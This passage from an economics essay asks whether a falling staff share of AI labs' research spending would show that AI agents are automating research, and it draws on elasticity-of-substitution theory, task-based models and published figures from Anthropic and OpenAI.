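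There is also evidence that a shared instrument makes researchers more productive. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* cites a study by Helmers and Overman of the Diamond Light Source, a British machine that produces intense X-rays for research. After it was built, nearby scientists published more relative to scientists elsewhere in the country. This suggests that equipment and researchers are complements, though not necessarily gross complements.

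Large purchases can make a single year's staff share misleading. At CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, personnel costs rose every year, from CHF 16.5m in 2022 to CHF 21.8m in 2025. Investment rose from CHF 12.6m in 2022 to CHF 63.3m in 2024, then fell to CHF 21.7m in 2025. The personnel share therefore fell from 39% to 19%, then rose to 33%. AI labs that rent their chips mostly avoid this problem because renting spreads the cost over the period of use.

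### Deep-learning research

The closest link between ordinary R&D and AI labs is an estimate of how much compute contributes to computer vision research. For *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson collected data on 151 models published between 2012 and 2021. The models either classify images or find objects in them, two tasks with standard tests.

They measured three things for each model:

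- **Progress:** how much the model improved on the earlier models that researchers used as a baseline at the time
- **Compute:** the number of operations in the final training run
- **Talent:** a score for the team, from a neural network trained on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict citations and the quality of the journal or conference from the authors' records

They then estimated

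ln(progress) = a × ln(talent) + b × ln(compute) + a term for the year

so a and b are output elasticities. The term for the year accounts for the knowledge available to everyone at the time. Under the ideal conditions, compute's share of research spending is b / (a + b).

| Task | Models | Elasticity of compute | Elasticity of talent | Implied compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 96 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% |
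| Finding objects | 40 | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% |
| Both | 136 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% |

Equipment accounted for about 3% to 20% of R&D spending in US university science and engineering in 2020, depending on the field. Vision research therefore seems to depend on equipment far more than most research does, but people still account for more than half of the implied budget.

In one respect, this is better evidence than the spending shares of AI labs, because it relates inputs directly to results and doesn't assume that anyone chose the inputs well. But the shares in the table are less certain than they appear, because talent has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. If a team with twice the score had four times the talent, the elasticity of talent would be half as large, and the lower estimate of compute's share for both tasks would rise from 34% to 51%.

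The compute data also leave out trial runs. As in Whitfill and Wu's data, a constant undercount would not bias the estimated elasticity of compute, but random variation in the undercount would make the estimate too low. Papers that report their compute may also come from teams that used it especially well, which would make the estimate too high.

Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and talent and found values very close to 1. Their method approximates the CES function around an elasticity of 1, so it would be less reliable if the true elasticity were far from 1.

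Compute made up about 66% of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and R&D compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 29% to 44% for vision research. If the elasticity were 1, cheaper compute alone couldn't explain this difference. The elasticity could be above 1, but research on large language models may also need more compute than vision research did, and Anthropic's figure includes final training runs and internal inference. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

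### What transfers to AI labs

CERN's experience shows that a shortage of people can limit progress even in a field built around a very expensive machine. An AI lab that spends a small share of its budget on staff may therefore still have too few researchers. Equipment shortages should hold back AI researchers more directly than physicists, though, because thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions at once, while an hour of chip time used for one experiment isn't available for another.

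AI labs also pay for labour outside the firm. When a lab rents chips, it indirectly pays the engineers who designed them and the technicians who run the data centre. Labs also buy training data from companies that pay people to write or grade answers, and this labour appears in neither their staff costs nor their compute costs. Whether to count such work depends on the question. A lab deciding whether to hire a researcher or rent more chips needs only the prices it faces, so its own accounts are the right source for estimating σ. Someone who wants to know how many people AI research employs also has to include the work that labs pay for through suppliers.

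Other fields are also a poor guide to σ at AI labs because the labs' equipment gets cheaper unusually fast. The trends in Whitfill and Wu's data imply that the price of compute halved relative to wages about every 15 months, whereas estimates of σ from factories come from much smaller changes in relative prices.

Second, an AI lab can buy its equipment in small amounts, which is necessary for spending shares to reflect elasticities. CERN can't buy 1% more of a collider, and its budget includes no annual charge for the LHC it has already built. CERN's personnel share is therefore very weak evidence about the elasticity of labour in particle physics.

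The biggest difference between AI labs and other research-intensive fields is that a lab's chips can also run AI agents that do some of the research. A synchrotron produces X-rays, but researchers still have to plan the experiment and interpret the results.

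## What a falling staff share would show about automation

If AI agents took over much of a lab's research, staff would probably account for a shrinking share of its research spending. But a smaller staff share wouldn't by itself show that agents had taken over, because the share can also fall when chips get cheaper or experiments get bigger. The lab may then need its researchers as much as ever.

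### Six ways for the staff share to fall

At least six changes could lower the share:

- Compute gets cheaper relative to pay and σ is above 1, so the lab buys so much more of it that its compute bill rises relative to its staff bill.
- Experiments need more compute and σ is below 1, so the lab pays for larger experiments instead of doing without them.
- Agents take over tasks that people used to do.
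- Agents add to the work of the existing staff, and the lab records their cost as compute.
- The lab buys compute before it hires the people who will use it.
- Serving, partner fees or other costs outside research grow, in a total that includes them.

Better accounts would make it possible to correct for the last three. An analyst who knew what the agents cost could count that spending as labour, and one with separate figures for research could leave out serving. If a lab bought compute ahead of hiring, its staff share should recover once hiring catches up, and a few more years of data would show the recovery. The other three changes affect research itself, and even perfect accounts wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

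### One fall, many values of σ

The obstacle is that a single economy's record of output, inputs and prices isn't enough to determine both σ and the bias of technical change, as Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (1978). Technical change is biased if it alters the ratio of inputs that firms would choose at unchanged prices. For example, a switch to larger experiments makes a lab want more compute per researcher even if chips and people cost the same.

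Suppose a lab uses one mix of compute and staff in 2024 and another in 2027, at different prices. If its research methods stayed the same, both mixes belong to one production function, and the change between them gives σ. If the methods changed, each mix belongs to a different production function, and a function with any σ could fit each one. More years of data don't help, because every year adds a new unknown along with the new observation. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare this to estimating the slope of a demand curve from prices and quantities alone, when either supply or demand could have shifted.

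If a lab's staff share of research spending falls from 40% to 20%, its ratio of compute spending to staff spending rises from 1.5 to 4, or about 2.67-fold. If wages also rise fourfold relative to the price of compute, one researcher's pay buys four times as much compute as before, so the lab uses about 10.7 times as much compute per researcher.

Let B be the compute that an experiment needs relative to the labour it needs, with B equal to 1 at the start. The lab cares about the price of an experiment, which changes with rB instead of r. The spending equation from the estimates of σ then becomes

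2.67 = (4 / B)^(σ − 1)

This is one equation with two unknowns, B and σ. If B stays at 1, σ is about 1.7. If σ is 0.7, the figure often quoted for American factories, B has to be about 105. The table gives other combinations that fit the same accounts equally well. The last column assumes that the labour an experiment needs hasn't changed.

| σ | Compute needed per experiment, relative to the start | Experiments per researcher, relative to the start |
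|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 times | 0.38 times |
| 0.7 | 105 times | 0.10 times |
| 0.9 | 73,000 times | 0.00015 times |
| 1.3 | 0.15 times | 70 times |
| 1.7 | Unchanged | 10.7 times |
| 2.6 | 2.2 times | 5 times |

We can rule out some of these rows as absurd, but only with knowledge from outside the accounts. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If wages double relative to compute prices every 15 months, roughly the trend in Whitfill and Wu's data, they take two and a half years to rise fourfold. The largest training runs would grow 32- to 56-fold in that time. If experiments grew in proportion, the fall from 40% to 20% would imply a σ of about 0.5 to 0.6.

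If better algorithms instead cut the compute an experiment needs by two-thirds each year, the same fall would imply a σ of about 1.2. The implied σ therefore depends on how the size of a useful experiment changes, which is also why Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree.

If σ is exactly 1, no value of B fits, because changes in prices or in the efficiency of either input leave spending shares unchanged. The staff share can still fall if the weights in the production function change, as they do when machines take over tasks.

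### Assumptions that would settle it

Under the 1978 result, economists can estimate σ if they assume something about how technology changed. They commonly assume that the bias follows a steady trend, so they add time to the regression and estimate σ from the remaining variation. Grossman and Oberfield object that this "simply assumes it away", since nobody can test the assumption without already knowing σ. The trend may also absorb all the slow changes in prices, leaving only brief fluctuations to which firms have little time to respond. The estimate would then understate long-run σ.

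In simulations, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, found that under some conditions one can recover both σ and the bias by estimating the production function together with the equations for firms' choice of inputs. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, tried this type of model on Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, which they considered unusually well suited to it. They found several competing solutions and could not clearly separate substitution from bias. Whitfill and Wu had data for only four labs, with at most 11 years for any one lab, so there is little reason to expect better results from AI spending.

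Another approach is to find price changes unrelated to technology. Grossman and Oberfield describe Devesh Raval's study of manufacturing plants, which used differences in local labour supply, such as those that arise when an area becomes a nicer place to live. AI labs offer few opportunities for this, because there are so few of them and they compete for the same researchers and chips. The rise in chip rents in 2026 isn't suitable, since demand from the labs themselves probably caused much of it.

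Labour's share of income in American manufacturing fell by more than 15 percentage points over several decades, and whether cheaper capital could explain the fall depends on σ. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated a σ of about 1.25 from differences between countries, which makes cheaper capital a possible cause. Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 comes from data on individual plants and requires no assumptions about the path of technology. At that value cheaper capital raises labour's share, so it can't explain the fall. They attribute most of the fall to biased technical change within industries and about a sixth to stagnating wages.

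Even if we knew σ for AI labs, we would know only the size of the bias, not its causes. Oberfield and Raval use "bias" to cover everything other than input prices, including automation, offshoring and changes in what consumers buy. At a lab, it would include the effects of agents, larger experiments and any changes in hiring limits.

Labs also use compute in two ways, which makes estimates of σ harder to interpret. Grossman and Oberfield discuss an economy in which equipment could complement skilled workers and replace unskilled ones. A regression that treats all capital or all labour as the same may then reveal little about whether capital and labour are substitutes. A lab's chips could likewise complement researchers when used for experiments and replace some of them when used to run agents. An estimate of σ from total compute would then partly depend on how the lab divided its chips between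 the two uses, which outsiders can't see.

### Automation in a task-based model

Task-based models describe automation more directly. They divide production into many tasks, assign each to people or machines, and let which tasks each performs change over time. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used such a model to study AI and economic growth. Tadepalli applies it to AI research, replacing capital with compute for running agents.

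Suppose agents do a fraction α of the tasks and people do the rest. Let w be a researcher's pay and p the cost of having agents do as much work as one researcher. Under the ideal conditions for reading spending shares as elasticities, Tadepalli's production function implies

spending on agents / spending on people = [α / (1 − α)] × (p / w)^(1 − σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The first factor rises as agents take over more tasks, which lowers people's share of spending. The second factor falls as agents get cheaper, which raises people's share when σ is below 1. Economists call this the Baumol effect. A lab that needs some of every task can't buy only the cheap ones, so the tasks that stay expensive take up a growing part of its budget.

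The table applies the formula to a lab's spending on cognitive work, meaning people and agents but not experiments.

| Tasks that agents do | Cost of an agent's work relative to a researcher's | People's share of spending on cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 50% |
| 75% | Equal | 25% |
| 75% | One-seventeenth | 50% |
| 75% | One-hundredth | 67% |

The lab has automated the same amount of work in each of the last three rows, so a stable or rising staff share is not evidence that automation has stalled.

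The share can also hold steady because a lab runs short of agents. If its chips can supply only three times as much labour as its human staff do, agents can't usefully take over more than 75% of the tasks, even if they can do 95%. Researchers then keep doing some work that agents could do, and people's share stays at 25% however capable the models become. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between research that AI could do at the same cost as people and research that it actually does. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people in jobs that AI can do.

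People may also acquire new tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed task-based models of automation in the wider economy, argue that new tasks for people can offset the loss of old ones. At an AI lab, one new task might be checking the results of thousands of agents.

Automation can also account for the fall in the staff share from 40% to 20% in the earlier example. Suppose people start with 40% of research tasks and chips do the other 60%, including running the experiments, at the same cost per task. With a σ of 0.7, a fourfold rise in relative wages would by itself raise the staff share of spending to about 50%. For that share to fall to 20%, the fraction of tasks done by people would have to fall from 40% to about 14%. The same spending figures are therefore consistent with a σ of 1.7 and no automation, a σ of 0.7 and much larger experiments, or a σ of 0.7 with experiments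 of the same size and extensive automation.

### What the model implies for AI research

Tadepalli's calibration implies that people's share of spending should be falling fast. He measures the progress of automation by AI's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, and the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If people did half the tasks and lost 60% of them to automation, an agent's work would have to become about 35 times cheaper relative to a researcher's to keep people's share of spending at 50%. He estimates that efficiency grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

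This prediction assumes that research tasks at AI labs have a similar distribution of lengths to the 96 tasks he uses from METR's test suite. If labs have far more work that takes months, or if a model's success on a test task doesn't mean that a lab can hand the real task to the model, people's share will fall more slowly.

In this model, the long-run direction of people's share of spending on cognitive work depends on whether research raises the supply of AI labour faster than the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output. If the ceiling rises faster, agents become the scarce input and people's share falls towards zero. If the supply of AI labour grows faster, people become the scarce input and their share rises towards 100%. The ceiling has the higher return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, so people's share eventually shrinks in those.

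A falling staff share doesn't imply runaway progress, though. In 37% of the simulations, automation proceeds fast enough to sustain an acceleration, but the efficiency of AI labour doesn't improve fast enough. People's share of spending falls towards zero in these cases, and progress still slows down if compute and human staff stay fixed. In another 7%, only efficiency improves fast enough, and people's share rises because the work only they can do is scarce.

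This model leaves out experiments, which also affect the staff share. If agents halve the cost of cognitive labour at a lab that spends 40% of its research budget on it and 60% on experiments, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.7, labour's share of spending falls to about 35%, even counting agents as labour. The staff share falls further, both because agents do some of the work and because the lab spends a larger share of its budget on experiments.

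### Predictions that differ

Evidence beyond spending makes the explanations easier to tell apart. The table lists what one would expect to see at a lab if each explanation were the main reason for a falling staff share.

| Main reason for the fall | Research headcount | Pay of researchers | Experiments per researcher | Internal inference | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compute, σ above 1 | Grows more slowly than compute | Rises somewhat | Rise a lot | No particular change | Grows with the number of experiments |
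| Larger experiments, σ below 1 | Grows more slowly than compute | Under pressure, as people wait for chips | Fall | No particular change | Grows much more slowly than compute |
| Agents take over tasks | Shrinks in the automated work, may grow elsewhere | Falls for skills that agents have, rises for scarce ones | Probably rise | Takes a growing share of research spending | Grows faster than staff and experiments can explain |
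| Agents add to existing work | No fall | Little change | Little change | Takes a growing share of research spending | Grows slightly faster |
| Compute bought ahead of hiring | Catches up later | Rises if the lab has to compete for recruits | Rise, or chips stand idle | May rise if agents use spare chips | Grows later than spending |
| Serving or other costs grow | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

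No single column would establish automation. Internal inference also rises if staff use agents for extra work of little value, and experiments per researcher also rise if compute gets cheaper. The best evidence would be a combination: internal inference takes a growing share of research spending, the lab employs fewer people for the work that agents now do, and research output grows faster than changes in staff and experiments can explain. A falling staff share would add a little to that evidence, but the combination would be convincing even if the share stayed the same.

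If compute became more expensive relative to researchers and the staff share still fell, substitution towards cheaper compute could not explain the fall. With σ above 1, the price change should have made the lab spend relatively more on staff.

Changes in how researchers spend their time would also be informative, perhaps more so than the amount of code they write. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* calculates that such an increase would raise a researcher's overall productivity about 2.8-fold, for any elasticity of substitution between coding and other work from 0.5 to 2. But researchers would spend less of their time on coding if the two are complements, and more if they are substitutes. Unlike code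 output, records of working time could therefore show whether the remaining human tasks are becoming the scarce ones.

Research output might also jump and then level off, even if the automation is real. In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI improves only one of two processes that a lab needs. If each process uses half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises by about 80%. Even unlimited further progress on that process could at most double the original efficiency.

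### The public data of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's accounts show a fall in staff share to which these tests can be applied. Personnel costs made up about 19% of its combined spending on staff and all compute, including serving, in the third quarter of 2025, 26% in the first half of 2026 and 15% in the third quarter of 2026. These figures exclude the restricted stock units whose cost Anthropic had not yet recorded.

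Automation is unlikely to explain the drop in staff share from 26% to 15%. Personnel costs in the third quarter were about 10% above their average in the previous two quarters, while compute costs more than doubled. Without the $5.0bn that Anthropic spent on short-term compute, the share would have stayed at 26%. This pattern fits well with growth in serving, or with buying compute ahead of hiring. But we don't know what the extra chips were used for, and some of them may have run research agents.

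A switch to cheaper compute doesn't explain the drop in staff share well, because the price of renting chips rose during 2026 and Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute. Pay also rose, so we can't be sure how the price of compute changed relative to the price of labour, but personnel costs per employee increased by only about 30% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

For the other tests, the public evidence is incomplete:

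| Quantity | Evidence for 2025 and 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research headcount | Anthropic's total staff grew by about 170% in a year | The number of researchers, and their tasks |
| Pay of researchers | Anthropic's personnel costs per employee rose by about 30% in a year | Researchers' pay, with shares valued when granted |
| Experiments per researcher | None | Everything |
| Internal inference | Its share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months | The share itself, and any figure for Anthropic |
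| Research output | METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before | A measure of output that one can compare with staff and experiments |

The headcount figure is hard to reconcile with wholesale replacement of people, but it fits every row in the table of predictions. A fast-growing lab can automate many tasks and still hire, especially if the tasks it hasn't automated limit its progress.

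We know more about which work Anthropic has automated than about what the automation cost. The company has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take and rated how much of each task AI does. But as Tadepalli points out, it published only totals, so outsiders can't check whether the automated tasks are also the ones for which it has stopped hiring. Weighting by staff time could also hide some automation, because a task that no longer takes any staff time drops out of the total if Anthropic updates the weights.

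The evidence on research output is the most favourable to automation. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Other measures of output are too uncertain to help much. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for all stages together. Comparing an old estimate of one kind with a new estimate of the other wouldn't reveal whether the pace of research had doubled.

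The internal inference row is at most half complete. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably take OpenAI's 100-fold rise as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, but internal inference could have ended up at 2% or 50% of research compute. Agents could explain only a very small fall in the staff share if the figure were 2%, but most of a large fall if it were 50%.

The number of experiments per researcher may be the most useful missing figure. In the example where the staff share falls from 40% to 20%, that number rises about elevenfold if σ is 1.7, but falls by nine-tenths if σ is 0.7 and larger experiments caused the drop in share. Even a rough count would distinguish the two cases, and labs could probably get one from the software that assigns jobs to their chips.
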